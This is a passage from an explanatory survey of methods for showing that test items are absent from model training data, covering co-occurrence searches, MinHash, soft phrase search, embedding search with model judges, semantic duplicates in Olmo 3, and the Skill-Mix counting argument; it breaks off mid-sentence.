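A researcher can avoid the search by inventing the facts. In *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2024), researchers fine-tuned models, including Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o, on made-up facts and then asked questions that required combining two facts. The models failed when both facts were invented but could succeed when one was invented and the other was real. These successes are strong evidence that a model can combine facts, because no web page could have linked the invented entity to the answer.

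Karmim, Martí and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure*, controlled the whole pretraining corpus. They invented 100,000 people, each with one friend, one enemy and six attributes, such as a birthday and an employer. The corpus contained ordinary biographies of everyone, but only one group also appeared in text that combined facts about two people, such as the birthday of somebody's friend. Karmim and colleagues then trained small GPT-2 models from scratch, fine-tuned them on two-step questions about three quarters of this exposed group, and tested them on the remaining quarter and on the people outside the group.

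They tried nine kinds of additional training text. With the most successful mixture, the model correctly answered 76% of two-step questions about the exposed people but only 1% about the unexposed people, even though it got 82% of the single facts about the unexposed people right. Accuracy on two-step questions about the unexposed people never exceeded 2% with any of the nine. Some of these failures are less informative because the model had forgotten many of the single facts, with accuracy on them as low as 37%, but the pattern holds in the mixtures where it remembered most of them.

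The successes are also open to question, because accuracy on the exposed group rose only when the training text included two-step facts that left out the person in the middle. For example, a sentence that gives the birthday of Zinedine's friend without naming the friend puts Zinedine's name next to the answer. A co-occurrence filter like the one for SOCRATES would presumably have removed such questions. Karmim and colleagues themselves suggest that the model learned associations for particular people instead of a general way to combine facts.

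Karmim and colleagues conclude that an entity must appear in text that combines facts during pretraining before a model can use it in a two-step answer. If this is right, searching for the first entity together with the answer is not enough. The test writer would also need to know whether the first entity appears in any text that combines facts, and every well-known person does. However, the successes with one invented fact are hard to reconcile with so strict a rule, because the invented entity did not appear in the pretraining data. The models in that experiment were also far larger than GPT-2.

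Model size may well explain the disagreement. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) includes a test in which the model must give a person's birth year that it can work out only through another person. Every model scored at least 99.1% on the one-step version. On the two-step version, only models with 8 billion parameters, trained on 1 trillion tokens, reached about 50%, and most of their advantage over random guessing vanished when the researchers added 500 tokens of background text. So a researcher who trains a model from scratch can be certain which combinations are absent, but may only be able to afford a model too small to combine facts.

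### Unseen pairs of adjectives and nouns

Searching only for adjacent words, the narrowest window, leaves many more pairs to test. For the homemade cat study, Ross and colleagues used 102 nouns and 12 adjectives, including six, such as "fake" and "counterfeit", that often mean the noun no longer applies. They had human ratings for 798 of the pairs, and 180 of these, or 23%, never occur in C4. The share was far smaller for the quiz questions in the previous section, probably mostly because quiz writers use phrases that people already say, while combining every adjective on a list with every noun produces many phrases that nobody has needed.

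In the first experiment, the models read a short description that made the answer clear. For example, a fake crowd might consist of paid actors, who do form a crowd, or of painted dummies on a film set. Every model except Llama 2 70B Chat was about as accurate on absent pairs as on frequent pairs, or more accurate. Llama 2 70B Chat chose "Unsure" more often for the absent pairs, which the scoring counted as wrong.

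However, this experiment covered only 28 pairs, and just six were absent from C4. Each pair had two descriptions, so a model's score on absent pairs was based on only 12 answers, and one mistake lowered it by 8 percentage points. A second experiment used all 798 pairs, without descriptions. The best model, Llama 3 70B Instruct, matched the spread of human answers as closely on the absent pairs as on the whole set. The larger experiment is therefore much better evidence that the models handled unfamiliar pairs.

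It is less clear that the pairs were unfamiliar. C4 stood in for undisclosed corpora, and Meta trained Llama 2 on about ten times as many tokens as C4 contains. A pair that occurs once, on average, in a corpus the size of C4 has a 37% chance of being missing from C4, but it would occur about ten times in a corpus ten times larger with the same mix of text. The search window is also so narrow that it would miss "this scarf is counterfeit". Ross and colleagues acknowledge that the training data may have included some of the pairs, but they note that a large gap in frequency would remain. The results support the more modest claim that the models did about as well on very rare pairs as on common ones. The results date from 2024, and the models are now old.

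### Testing a model before it meets a pair

When test phrases come from ordinary writing, even adjacent word pairs are rarely absent from the training data. In *Black Big Boxes*, Jumelet, Bylinina and colleagues (2024) studied adjective order, such as English speakers' preference for "large wooden box" over "wooden large box". They collected 9,396 sentences with two adjectives before a noun, swapped the adjectives, and checked which version each model gave a higher probability. For the largest Pythia model, it was the original order in 91.7% of cases. A later revision of the paper adds newer models, including Olmo 3 and Qwen3, which scored between 89% and 91%.

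Much of this could be memorization. Jumelet and colleagues used infini-gram to count both orders of each adjective pair in the Pile, Pythia's training corpus, and found that choosing the more frequent order gave the right answer 86.8% of the time. To test for something beyond memorization, they needed pairs that were absent from the Pile, but only 39 of the 9,396 were, too few for a reliable result.

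Using rarer pairs would have required many human judgements to establish which order was correct, so Jumelet and colleagues used Pythia's checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved at many points during training. Pythia's developers published these along with the order of the training data. A pair that is common in the Pile as a whole may not have appeared by an early checkpoint. The researchers went through the first 10% of training, about 29.4 billion tokens, and recorded every batch in which each pair appeared, which took less than an hour on a laptop. They could then test each checkpoint on pairs that had not yet appeared in either order.

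At their peak, the models chose the natural order for about 85% of these pairs, compared with 50% for guessing. The score then fell as training continued. Jumelet and colleagues think this happened because the remaining unseen pairs were harder, rather than because the models got worse at generalising. This is plausible because each later group of unseen pairs is a subset of the earlier ones. Common pairs leave the group early, so those that remain are increasingly unusual.

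This method can test ordinary phrases like "large wooden box", so it avoids much of the oddness of searching for rare combinations. It also searches the model's real training data rather than a proxy corpus. Its main limitation is that it can only show what a model could do early in training. Pythia formed most of its preferences about adjective order within the first 1.4% of training, so an early checkpoint was good enough. But even the models in *Physics of Language Models* could barely answer two-step questions after a trillion tokens, and most well-known entities would have appeared together in the training data long before the ability developed. The counts also cover only adjacent adjectives, so "large wooden" would still count as new to a model whose training data included "large old wooden box".

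### Objects in captions and objects in pictures

The same problem arises with CLIP, a type of model that learns to match images with captions. In *Pretraining Frequency Predicts Compositional Generalization of CLIP on Real-World Tasks*, Wiedemer, Sharma and colleagues (2025) looked for test images and captions with new combinations of familiar objects. They searched each model's pretraining data for 945 nouns. A test item counted as new if every object in it appeared at least once in that data but no training example contained all of them. The window was therefore one image and its caption.

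This definition is lenient for items with more than two objects. An image of a dog, a ball and a broom counts as new even if thousands of training images show a dog with a ball, as long as none shows all three. Wiedemer and colleagues leave such partial overlaps for later work.

CLIP did about as well on new combinations as on known ones when it had to find the image for a caption, and slightly worse when it had to find the caption for an image. Its success depended on how often the individual objects appeared in training. Wiedemer and colleagues summarised this with the geometric mean:

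average frequency = (f₁ × f₂ × … × fₙ)^(1/n)

Here f₁ to fₙ are the numbers of training examples that contain each object. If one object appears in a million examples and another in 100, the geometric mean is 10,000, while the ordinary average is just over 500,000. The geometric mean therefore stays low if any object is rare. CLIP's success rate rose steadily with the geometric mean, even for new combinations, so the rarest object in a combination seems to limit CLIP's success on it.

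It is hard to decide what a training example contains. Wiedemer and colleagues counted an object only if the caption named it and an image-recognition program also found it in the picture. But people rarely mention everything in a photograph. If a picture captioned "our new puppy" also shows a broom, the search doesn't count puppy and broom as occurring together, although CLIP processed the whole image. New combinations made up 17–44% of the test items that start from a caption but 89–98% of those that start from an image. Wiedemer and colleagues attribute the gap to background objects that captions mention inconsistently. The model may therefore have been trained on images that contain many of the combinations in the second group, even though no caption names all the objects together.

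Counting an object only when both the caption and the recognition program indicate it makes sense for showing that a model knows the object, because false detections would inflate the count. To show that two objects never occur together, it would be safer to count an object when either one indicates it. That would remove more test items, but the rest would be more likely to be new.

Qu and Xie (2025), in *Impact of Pretraining Word Co-occurrence on Compositional Generalization in Multimodal Models*, found that the pairing itself matters too. They measured how often two words share a caption compared with what chance would predict, using a quantity called pointwise mutual information (PMI):

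PMI(a, b) = log [ p(a, b) ÷ (p(a) × p(b)) ]

The numerator is the probability that a caption contains both words, and the denominator is what that probability would be if the words were independent. A PMI of zero means the words occur together exactly as often as expected by chance, and a negative PMI means they occur together less often. Because the formula divides by the frequency of each word, a pair of common words can still have a low PMI.

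Qu and Xie used an image generator to draw 200,000 pairs of objects and had CLIP identify one object in each picture. Accuracy was 14 percentage points lower for the 5% of pairs with the lowest PMI than for the 5% with the highest. Larger versions of CLIP narrowed the gap only from 14.8 to 13.4 points. Qu and Xie also found a gap of 10 points when they pasted small pictures of other objects into real photographs, which suggests that the effect wasn't just due to the generator drawing unusual pairs badly. LLaVA, a model that answers questions about images using visual information from CLIP, tended to answer "yes" when a question mentioned things that often occur together, whether or not that was correct.

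The two studies can be reconciled because they tested different kinds of combinations. Wiedemer and colleagues took theirs from real photographs, so even the new ones were of things that somebody had found together. Qu and Xie deliberately included pairs that people seldom mention together, and some that never shared a caption. CLIP may do well on new but ordinary combinations and worse on stranger ones. If a model scores badly on absent combinations, a test writer should therefore check its score on pairs that are present but rare, because that score may already be low.

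## Approximate and meaning-based matching

A co-occurrence search finds only the names the test writer thought to list. Approximate matching finds text that differs from the test item by a few words, and meaning-based matching looks for the same content in any wording. Both can find texts the test writer didn't anticipate, but which texts count as matches depends on the similarity cut-off researchers choose.

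### MinHash

MinHash is a fast way to estimate how many n-grams two documents share. Broder, in *On the resemblance and containment of documents* (1997), described the method and used it to group near-copies among 30 million web pages. Developers still use it to remove duplicate pages from pretraining corpora. It estimates a quantity called Jaccard similarity:

J(A, B) = number of n-grams in both A and B ÷ number of n-grams in A, B or both

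Each distinct n-gram counts once. Take these two sentences:

- A: "a homemade cat is not a real cat"
- B: "a homemade cat is not a living cat"

A and B each have seven 2-grams and share five. "A real" and "real cat" are only in A, while "a living" and "living cat" are only in B. That makes nine 2-grams in all, so J is 5 ÷ 9, or 0.56.

Comparing the full n-gram lists for every pair of documents would take far too long. MinHash instead uses hash functions, which give each n-gram a number that looks random but is always the same for that n-gram. For each document, the program keeps only the smallest number from each hash function. The table shows two hash functions with invented values.

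| 2-gram | Sentence | First function | Second function |
|---|---|---|---|
| a homemade | both | 52 | 31 |
| homemade cat | both | 17 | 64 |
| cat is | both | 88 | 45 |
| is not | both | 34 | 72 |
| not a | both | 61 | 90 |
| a real | A | 23 | 12 |
| real cat | A | 75 | 58 |
| a living | B | 46 | 39 |
| living cat | B | 93 | 27 |

With the first function, the smallest number is 17 for both sentences. With the second, it is 12 for A and 27 for B. Each of the nine 2-grams is equally likely to get the lowest number. The two sentences have the same minimum if that 2-gram is one of the five they share, and different minimums otherwise, so the chance of a match is 5 in 9, which equals J. With many hash functions, the fraction of them that give matching minimums is an estimate of J. *SomaliWeb v1* (2026), which describes a corpus of Somali web pages, uses 64 functions, which gives a standard error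 of √(J(1 − J) ÷ 64), or about 0.06 for our two sentences.

A large corpus has billions of documents, so even comparing 64 numbers for every pair is too slow. *SomaliWeb v1* divides the 64 minimums into 16 bands of four and compares two documents only if they agree on a whole band. The probability of this is:

chance of comparison = 1 − (1 − J⁴)¹⁶

This chance is 3% when J is 0.2, 64% when it is 0.5 and over 99.9% when it is 0.8. *Mix, MinHash, and Match* (2025) uses 14 bands of eight, which lowers the chance to 5% at 0.5 but keeps it at 92% at 0.8. In both cases, the program then discards pairs with a similarity below 0.8. *Deduplicating Training Data Makes Language Models Better* (2021) also compares the two token sequences in order, again with a cut-off of 0.8.

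These settings work for removing near-identical pages, but they are too strict to support a claim of absence. Our sentences A and B differ by only one word, yet they would not count as a match. *SomaliWeb v1* uses 3-grams, so a copy with one word changed in the middle reaches 0.8 only if the test item has at least 29 words.

Lowering the cut-off doesn't help with a real paraphrase:

- C: "kittens sewn from old shirts aren't truly feline"

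C makes much the same point as A but shares no words with it, so J is 0. An unrelated text would score no lower.

A high score can also mislead. "A real cat is not a homemade cat" has the same seven 2-grams as A, so J is 1 even though the word order is different. Broder noted this weakness, and that longer n-grams reduce it but make the measure more sensitive to small edits. The weakness is a serious problem for tests that depend on word order, such as whether a model that knows "X saw Y" also understands "Y saw X".

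Jaccard similarity is also low when a long page quotes a short test item. Broder defined a second measure, containment, for this case. It divides the number of shared n-grams by the number in the test item alone. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes using both measures on a corpus of 23.8 trillion tokens. To remove duplicate documents, the company used MinHash and then counted the insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one document into the other. To remove test items, it used containment, deleting any training document with at least 30% of an item's 13-grams.

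### Widening the query with word vectors

The previous methods treat "counterfeit" and "fake" as unrelated words. SoftMatcha 2 represents each word by a vector, called an embedding, learned from the contexts in which the word appears. Words used in similar contexts get similar vectors, so the search can accept "silver" in place of "gold". It can also allow for an extra or missing word.

The difficulty is the number of possible phrases. If each word in a five-word query has ten acceptable replacements, there are 100,000 phrases to look up. SoftMatcha 2 avoids most of them by building up the phrase from the left. For the query "olympics gold medal", it works like this:

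1. It lists words similar to "olympics", such as "olympic" and "paralympics", looks each one up in a suffix array, and drops those that aren't in the corpus.
2. It extends each remaining word with words similar to "gold", giving phrases such as "olympic silver", and drops those that aren't in the corpus.
3. It extends the remaining phrases with words similar to "medal" and looks them up in the same way.

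Dropping a phrase at step 2 never causes a missed match, because if the corpus lacks the beginning of a phrase, it lacks the whole phrase. It also saves a lot of work. In one test on 8.6 billion tokens, a typical five-word query had about 10,700 sufficiently similar phrases, but only 29 of them occurred in the corpus. On the full 1.4 trillion tokens of FineWeb-Edu, a corpus of educational web pages, 95% of searches took less than 0.28 seconds.

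The program scores each phrase by comparing its words with those of the query. If c₁ to cₘ are the similarities of the m word pairs, the score is:

score = 1 − log_β [ 1 + (β^(1 − c₁) − 1) + … + (β^(1 − cₘ) − 1) ]

The developers set β to 10,000, which makes the score depend mainly on the least similar pair of words. For example, "gold" and "bronze" have a similarity of 0.63, and "medal" and "medals" have 0.85. As a match for "gold medal", "bronze medals" scores 0.62, just below the lower of those two similarities. Each inserted or missing word reduces the score further, but a word such as "the" reduces it only slightly.

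Many phrases that seem absent after an exact search have similar matches in this wider search. When the developers ran 400 English queries on FineWeb-Edu, an exact search that ignored capitalization found nothing for 23 of them, but the soft search found something similar for 14 of those 23.

Some of the similar phrases mean something different. Opposites tend to appear in the same contexts, so they get similar vectors. In a German corpus, a search for "I love books, but" returned "I hate books". A search for "counterfeit scarf" could also return "counterfeit watch", which is a different combination, so somebody has to read the matches.

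The developers tested SoftMatcha 2 on seven benchmarks, including MMLU, the school mathematics set GSM8K and the programming set HumanEval. They flagged questions by the same 80% rule as Xu and colleagues, but with ten-token windows, and counted a window as matched if FineWeb-Edu contained a phrase that scored 0.6 or more. Exact matching alone flagged 338 of the 2,564 questions (13.2%). The soft search flagged another 36, and the developers judged 29 of these to be real contamination.

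Eighteen of the 29 had nearly the same wording as the question. Most of these differed only in punctuation or a word or two. One benchmark question is "What do you call three consecutive strikes in bowling?", and a web page has the same question with "we" in place of "you". The other 11 had the same template but different details, usually numbers. One benchmark problem is to find the larger of two numbers whose sum is 25 and whose difference is 11. A web page has the same problem with 139 and 19, followed by a worked solution.

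Real matches were hard to distinguish from false ones. The developers counted "What is 163/4?" as contamination of "What is 123 / 8?", but counted a worked example of the greatest common divisor of 30 and 56 as a false match for a question about 25 and 55. Other readers might reasonably have reached a number somewhat different from 29.

Like Xu and colleagues, the developers don't report what share of contaminated questions the search missed. The program only replaces one word with one word, so it can't match "U.S." with "United States", or "homemade cat" with "a cat that she made herself". The developers suggest adding together the vectors of neighbouring words, but this would greatly increase the number of phrases to check.

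### Embedding search with a judge

Comparing embeddings of whole passages removes the need to match word for word. The usual measure of how close two embeddings a and b are is their cosine similarity:

cos(a, b) = (a₁b₁ + a₂b₂ + … + aₙbₙ) ÷ (|a| × |b|)

Here |a| is the square root of a₁² + … + aₙ². For embeddings of two numbers, (3, 4) and (4, 3) have a similarity of 24 ÷ 25, or 0.96, while (3, 4) and (4, −3) have a similarity of 0. Real embeddings have many more numbers, but the calculation is the same.

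Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) used this method in *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization* to look for semantic duplicates in Olmo 3's training data. They define a semantic duplicate as a training example with the same algorithm or logical structure as a test item, so that learning to solve the example is enough to solve the item. The two may be about completely different subjects, and the training example may pose a more general problem that includes the test item as a special case.

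Their main search covered two sets of programming problems: MBPP, which has basic Python tasks, and CodeForces, which has harder problems from programming contests. It had four steps:

1. They computed embeddings for a random 1% of the pretraining data and for all the data used to fine-tune the model into Olmo 3 Instruct. This came to about 260 gigabytes of text and took two days on eight graphics processors.
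2. They compared each test item with every training text and, in each of five datasets, selected the 0.1% with the highest cosine similarity.
3. They took 100 of these from each dataset, either the closest or a random sample, and had the language model Gemini 3 Flash judge whether each was a semantic duplicate.
4. They had a stronger model, Gemini 3 Pro, check the pairs that the first model had accepted.

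The pairs needed a judge because cosine similarity alone is not enough to identify duplicates. Almost no pairs with a similarity below 0.35 were duplicates, but even above 0.8, only 60–85% were.

The 100 closest matches from each dataset included at least one semantic duplicate for every MBPP item and for 75.9% of CodeForces items. One MBPP task asks for the maximum difference between the number of 0s and 1s in any part of a binary string, and its duplicate asks for the largest sum of consecutive numbers in a list. The first problem becomes the second if each 0 counts as 1 and each 1 as −1. Another test item calculates the volume of a sphere in Python, and the matching training text does so in a different programming language.

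Spiesberger and colleagues had a language model sort 2,350 of the duplicate pairs by type.

| Relation of the training text to the test item | CodeForces | MBPP |
|---|---|---|
| Almost the same text | 15.3% | 2.2% |
| Paraphrase in the same language | 9.9% | 19.3% |
| Different programming language | 0.3% | 7.9% |
| Different human language | 1.6% | 1.0% |
| Complementary problem, such as finding odd numbers instead of even ones | 1.6% | 4.1% |
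| More general problem | 8.0% | 22.6% |
| Different problem with the same algorithm | 63.2% | 42.9% |

They then ran the confirmed pairs through the filters that developers use to remove test items. GPT-4's 50-character rule removed the most, 6.5% of the CodeForces pairs and 0.3% of the MBPP pairs. MinHash with a cut-off of 0.8, combined with 13-gram containment, removed 0.09% of the CodeForces pairs and none of the MBPP pairs. All the filters together removed 10.9% and 0.6%, respectively. These figures may understate the filters' effectiveness, because Olmo 3's developers had already filtered their data and may have removed the easiest cases. Still, most of the types in the table share so little wording with the test item that no filter based on n-grams could find them.

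The search also found exact copies that filtering had missed. At least 49.5% of the test items from ZebraLogic, a set of logic puzzles, were in the data for the last stage of Olmo 3 Instruct's training. The developers have since corrected this.

### How reliable the judge is

Spiesberger and colleagues labelled 190 pairs by hand to check the first judge. It recognised at least 96% of the pairs in which the two problems were the same. It did worse when the test item was a special case of the training problem, missing 30.4% of such pairs for CodeForces and 16.5% for MBPP. It wrongly accepted at most 5.5% of the pairs that weren't duplicates. They conclude that the true contamination rates are higher than those they report, since the judge misses real duplicates more often than it accepts false ones.

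That conclusion is less secure than it sounds, because an item counts as contaminated if even one of its candidates is judged a duplicate. The judge accepted 4.5% of unrelated MBPP pairs as duplicates. At that rate, 100 unrelated candidates would produce four or five false duplicates, enough to make almost any item look contaminated. The second judge must have removed some of these errors, but its error rate is unknown.

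This probably makes little difference for MBPP. About 40% of the randomly chosen candidates were duplicates, far more than errors could explain. A large corpus is also likely to contain other code for tasks as simple as picking out the even numbers in a list.

The CodeForces figure is less certain, and the true share of problems with a duplicate in the searched data could be lower than 75.9% as well as higher. Spiesberger and colleagues confirmed 1,150 duplicate pairs for 468 problems. Each problem had 100 candidates from each of five datasets, so these are only about 0.5% of the pairs, and even a very low rate of false positives could account for many of them. The first judge accepted none of the unrelated CodeForces pairs in the hand-labelled set, but that set had only 23 such pairs, too few to reveal an error rate of 0.5%. However, the closest match alone was a duplicate for 28.4% of the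 problems, which rare random errors would not explain.

For a claim of absence, the judge should count doubtful cases as matches, just as a co-occurrence search should include doubtful names. Reflection AI used a similar series of checks on its competitive programming data. It applied word-based matching, then embeddings, then a language model that checked whether a training solution would solve the test problem after only mechanical changes. This definition of a match is narrower than the one Spiesberger and colleagues use, since adapting a solution to a different problem with the same algorithm may take more than mechanical changes.

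### How duplicates affect scores

To test whether models gain anything from semantic duplicates, Spiesberger and colleagues divided three benchmarks in half, fine-tuned Olmo 3 on duplicates of one half and tested it on both halves. The benchmarks were MBPP, ZebraLogic and MuSR, a set of long murder mysteries in which the model has to identify the killer. The researchers wrote the duplicates with the help of language models, for instance by building a new story around the same clues. As a control, they also tested the model on a related benchmark to see whether it had improved more generally.

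The table shows accuracy on the half with no duplicates in the fine-tuning data. Ranges cover several ways of making the duplicates.

| Benchmark | Before fine-tuning | After exact copies | After semantic duplicates | Control, before and after semantic duplicates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MuSR | 66.0% | 87.3% | 86.0–87.9% | 28.3%, then 28.3–29.8% |
| ZebraLogic | 36.9% | 43.4% | 28.4–36.8% | 50.1%, then 49.3–50.7% |
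| MBPP | 46.4% | 48.8% | 53.6% | 55.3%, then 67.0% |

On MuSR, accuracy rose by about 20 percentage points on the held-out items, just as much as on the items with duplicates. So training on other stories of the same kind was enough to improve accuracy, even without a version of the particular story being tested. A test writer who removes only the items with duplicates would miss this effect.

Spiesberger and colleagues call these gains shallow, meaning that they extend to other items in the same benchmark but not to related tasks. The controls are too weak to establish this, as the researchers partly acknowledge. The control for MuSR was another set of detective stories, on which Olmo 3 scored 28% and random guessing would score about 24%, so the test may have been too hard to show any improvement. The control for the logic puzzles was a set of science questions, which hardly tests the same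 ability. The control for MBPP was HumanEval, where accuracy rose by almost 12 points, which looks like a general improvement in programming.

The fine-tuning data also included step-by-step reasoning written by Claude Opus 4.5, which scores 91.6% on MuSR. Olmo 3's accuracy was about four points lower when a weaker model wrote the reasoning, so part of the gain came from imitating a better solver.

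As a further control, they fine-tuned the model on the training texts that were closest to the test items without duplicating them. This had little effect on performance on MuSR or MBPP, and they conclude that similarity of topic isn't enough to improve it. For MuSR, however, even the closest texts had a cosine similarity of only about 0.4 to the test items, so these texts probably had little in common with murder mysteries.

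A second experiment used a more realistic number of duplicates. For a given MBPP item, about 40% of the closest 0.1% of texts were duplicates, or 4 in every 10,000 training examples. Spiesberger and colleagues therefore replaced 500 of 10,000 ordinary fine-tuning examples with four semantic duplicates of each of 125 MuSR items. After ten passes through the data, Olmo 3, Qwen3 and Qwen3.5 all scored 10 to 11 percentage points higher on the held-out items than they did without the duplicates.

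The amount is realistic for a single MBPP item, but murder mysteries made up 5% of the fine-tuning set, which is a lot for one benchmark. Olmo 3 showed no advantage after five passes, and about half of its later advantage came from the score of the model trained without duplicates falling. The results for the two Qwen models are more convincing, since both were already ahead at five passes. These results make it likely that semantic duplicates can raise scores, but they don't show how much duplicates have raised any model's published scores.

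### Why the two searches find such different rates

SoftMatcha 2 and exact matching together found contamination in about 14% of test items, while the embedding search found it in 76% and 100%. Much of the gap must come from how each defines a match. SoftMatcha 2 requires similar words in a similar order through most of the question. In the embedding search, two problems can match by sharing only an algorithm, and this loosest type of match was the most common for both CodeForces and MBPP. A word-level search would miss nearly all of those pairs.

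The corpora also differ. FineWeb-Edu consists of educational web pages, while Olmo 3's data includes code and large sets of questions with model answers. The CodeForces duplicates were especially common in one of the question-and-answer sets, where many examples look just like test items.

The difference in benchmarks would produce a gap even if everything else were equal. Most items in the SoftMatcha 2 test cover knowledge or mathematics, and none of the 36 items that the soft search added came from HumanEval, the only programming benchmark. Common programming tasks, such as flattening a list or sorting a dictionary, have far more equivalent versions than a question about one historical quotation. Nobody has run both searches on the same corpus and benchmarks, so it isn't known how much each difference contributes to the gap.

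### What a 1% sample can show

The duplicates that Spiesberger and colleagues found are in the training data, however small a part of it they searched. A search that finds nothing is harder to interpret. If the full corpus contains m copies of an item and each has a 1% chance of being in the sample, the probability that the sample misses all of them is:

probability of finding none = 0.99^m

| Copies in the full corpus | Probability that a 1% sample contains none |
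|---|---|
| 1 | 99% |
| 10 | 90% |
| 100 | 37% |
| 300 | 5% |
| 460 | 1% |

Finding no copies therefore gives 95% confidence that the corpus contains no more than about 300, but it could still contain any number up to that limit. A 10% sample would lower the limit to about 30. A researcher would have to search 95% of the corpus to have a 95% chance of finding a copy that appears only once.

The limit is higher if the search can miss copies that are in the sample. Suppose it detects only 70% of them, roughly the judge's success rate for CodeForces problems that are special cases of a training problem. Each copy then has a 0.7% chance of being found, and the limit rises from 300 to about 430.

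Spiesberger and colleagues reviewed the closest matches to MuSR's 250 mysteries by hand and found no duplicates, or even similar problems, in either the pretraining sample or the fine-tuning data. They searched all of the fine-tuning data, so that result is about as strong as the method allows. They searched only a sample of the pretraining data, so any one of the mysteries could still have up to about 300 duplicates there.

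The result is stronger for the benchmark as a whole, because the same calculation applies to all the duplicates together if they are in separate documents. The total for the 250 mysteries is therefore also unlikely to exceed 300. That rules out widespread contamination but still allows one duplicate for every mystery. With exactly one each, the sample would miss all 250 about 8% of the time.

Duplicates may not be in separate documents, though. If someone put the whole benchmark in a single file and that file entered the corpus, a 1% sample would miss the file, and every mystery in it, 99% of the time. The embedding search also left out the long documents from a later stage of Olmo 3's training, so the calculation doesn't cover them.

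Embedding the full pretraining data would remove the sampling problem. At the speed Spiesberger and colleagues report, the same eight processors would take about 200 days. Most academic groups could not afford this, but it would cost little compared with training a large model. A developer would have to do it only once, since the stored embeddings could be reused for later tests, but a judge would still have to examine the closest matches for each new item.

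## Counting arguments that claim novelty without a search

A test writer can search a corpus for a phrase such as "homemade cat", but not for every text that combines a metaphor with a false excuse. For combinations of skills, some researchers instead estimate how many of the possible combinations the corpus could contain. If a model succeeds on more combinations than that, some of them must be absent from the corpus. The calculation requires only the size of the corpus and the frequency of each skill, but small errors in either can change the result completely.

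### The Skill-Mix test

*SKILL-MIX* (Yu, Kaur and colleagues, 2023) is a test designed for this kind of argument. It uses 101 language skills and 100 topics. Every skill has an entry or listing in Wikipedia, so a model should already have learned it. For each test item, a program picks k skills and one topic at random. The model must show all k skills in at most k − 1 sentences on the topic. The instructions define each skill and give an example, and the model gets a chance to improve its first answer.

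In one item with k = 4, the topic was dueling and the skills were metaphor, self-serving bias, everyday physics and statistical syllogism (applying a rule that is usually true to a particular case). GPT-4 wrote a boast by a duelist who calls the fight a "dance with steel" and is as sure of winning as he is that a dropped object will fall. He reasons that he must be nimble because most famous duelists are, and says that only uneven ground could make him lose. Yu and colleagues took the k = 4 test themselves and averaged over seven minutes per item.

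An answer earned one point for each skill, one for staying on the topic, one for making sense and one for keeping to the length limit. GPT-4 graded each answer three times, and the majority decided each point. Models wrote three answers for each combination, which counted as a success if at least one answer got full marks.

### The theory behind the test

The idea came from Arora and Goyal (2023), in *A Theory for Emergence of Complex Skills in Language Models*, who are also among Skill-Mix's authors. They treat a corpus as a collection of short texts, each of which takes several randomly chosen skills to understand. Their argument has three steps:

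1. Experiments show that a model ten times as large, trained on ten times as much text, makes about half as much avoidable error when it predicts the next word. Arora and Goyal assume that it also misunderstands about half as many texts.
2. Suppose we join the texts in pairs. A pair is about twice as likely as a single text to contain something the model misunderstands, so the larger model fails on pairs about as often as the smaller one failed on single texts.
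3. Each pair of texts uses twice as many random skills, which we can group into pairs of skills. The larger model should therefore be as good with pairs of skills as the smaller one was with single skills.

Arora and Goyal imagine a model that is good at 10,000 single skills after training on 10 billion tokens. Each tenfold increase in scale doubles the number of skills a model can combine. After three increases, its successor has trained on 10 trillion tokens and can handle most sets of eight skills. There are about 2.5 × 10²⁷ such sets. The corpus would cover less than 0.1% of them even if a new passage started at every token and used 100 of the skills.

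That conclusion holds however the skills are distributed, because there isn't enough text to cover the sets. But the ability to combine eight skills is a prediction of the theory, and it concerns understanding text, not writing it. Skill-Mix measures how well models combine skills, but it uses a much shorter list of skills. The version that Yu and colleagues used for their argument has 84 skills, which gives about 3.1 billion ways to choose five skills and a topic. RedPajama, which they used for their estimates, has up to 50 billion sentences. There are therefore too few combinations to show by counting alone that any are missing, so the argument also has to use the rarity of each skill.

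### The calculation

Let p_s be the average share of short texts that show a given skill, p_t the average share that are on a given topic, and L the number of sentences in the corpus. A short text can start at any sentence, so L is also roughly the number of short texts. If skills and topics occur independently of each other, we can multiply their frequencies:

expected occurrences of a combination = p_s^k × p_t × L

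Yu and colleagues estimated that p_s is at most 0.0144, p_t at most 0.0022 and L at most 50 billion. The table shows the results, and its last column leaves out the topic.

| Skills (k) | Expected occurrences on a given topic | Expected occurrences on any topic |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 22,800 | 10.4 million |
| 3 | 328 | 149,000 |
| 4 | 4.7 | 2,150 |
| 5 | 0.068 | 31 |
| 6 | 0.00098 | 0.45 |

An expected number of 0.068 means that at most 6.8% of combinations of five skills and a topic should be in the corpus. The share is lower if some of them occur more than once. Yu and colleagues then make the assumption least favourable to the model's originality, which is that it succeeds on every combination it has seen. Any successes beyond 6.8% of all combinations must then be new:

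share of successes that are new ≥ 1 − (expected occurrences ÷ success rate)

If a model's success rate is 1.5 times the rate expected from combinations in its training data, at least one third of its successes (1 − 1/1.5) are new combinations. Yu and colleagues therefore require a success rate above this threshold, which is 10.2% for five skills (k = 5) and 0.15% for six (k = 6). GPT-4 scored 12% and 8%. By the formula, at least 43% of its successes with five skills were new, and about 99% of those with six.

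Yu and colleagues present this as evidence that GPT-4 is more than a "stochastic parrot", the phrase Emily Bender and her co-authors used for a model that only stitches together language from its training data. The scores are from 2023, and GPT-4 is now several generations old, so they are mainly useful as a worked example of the method.

Using average frequencies is safe if the skills are independent, because uneven frequencies can only lower the average number of occurrences. For example, two skills that each appear in 2% of texts should occur together in 0.04% of them. If one appears in 1% and the other in 3%, the average is still 2%, but they should occur together in only 0.03%.

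The last column of the table weakens the claim about five skills. Each set of five is expected to occur 31 times in RedPajama across all topics, so the combinations are new only because of the topic. A model could have learned from a passage about chess that used the same five skills and adapted it to sewing. Each set of four skills is also expected about five times on a given topic, so a typical new combination is only one skill away from something in the corpus. With six skills, the set itself becomes fairly rare, but about a third of the sets should still occur somewhere in the corpus.

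### A handful of successes

GPT-4's original score with k = 5 was 36%. It fell to 24% when Yu and colleagues stopped giving points for skills that the answer mentioned by name, as in "this is a red herring", and to 12% when they also removed the 17 skills that appear in at least 5% of texts. The corresponding scores for k = 6 were 29%, 19% and 8%. Only the last score in each series can be compared with the expected numbers above, because the estimate of p_s leaves out the common skills.

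Removing those skills left few test items. Yu and colleagues had tested 100 combinations for each k, drawn from all 101 skills, and kept only the ones made up entirely of the remaining 84. The chance that five randomly chosen skills all come from the 84 is:

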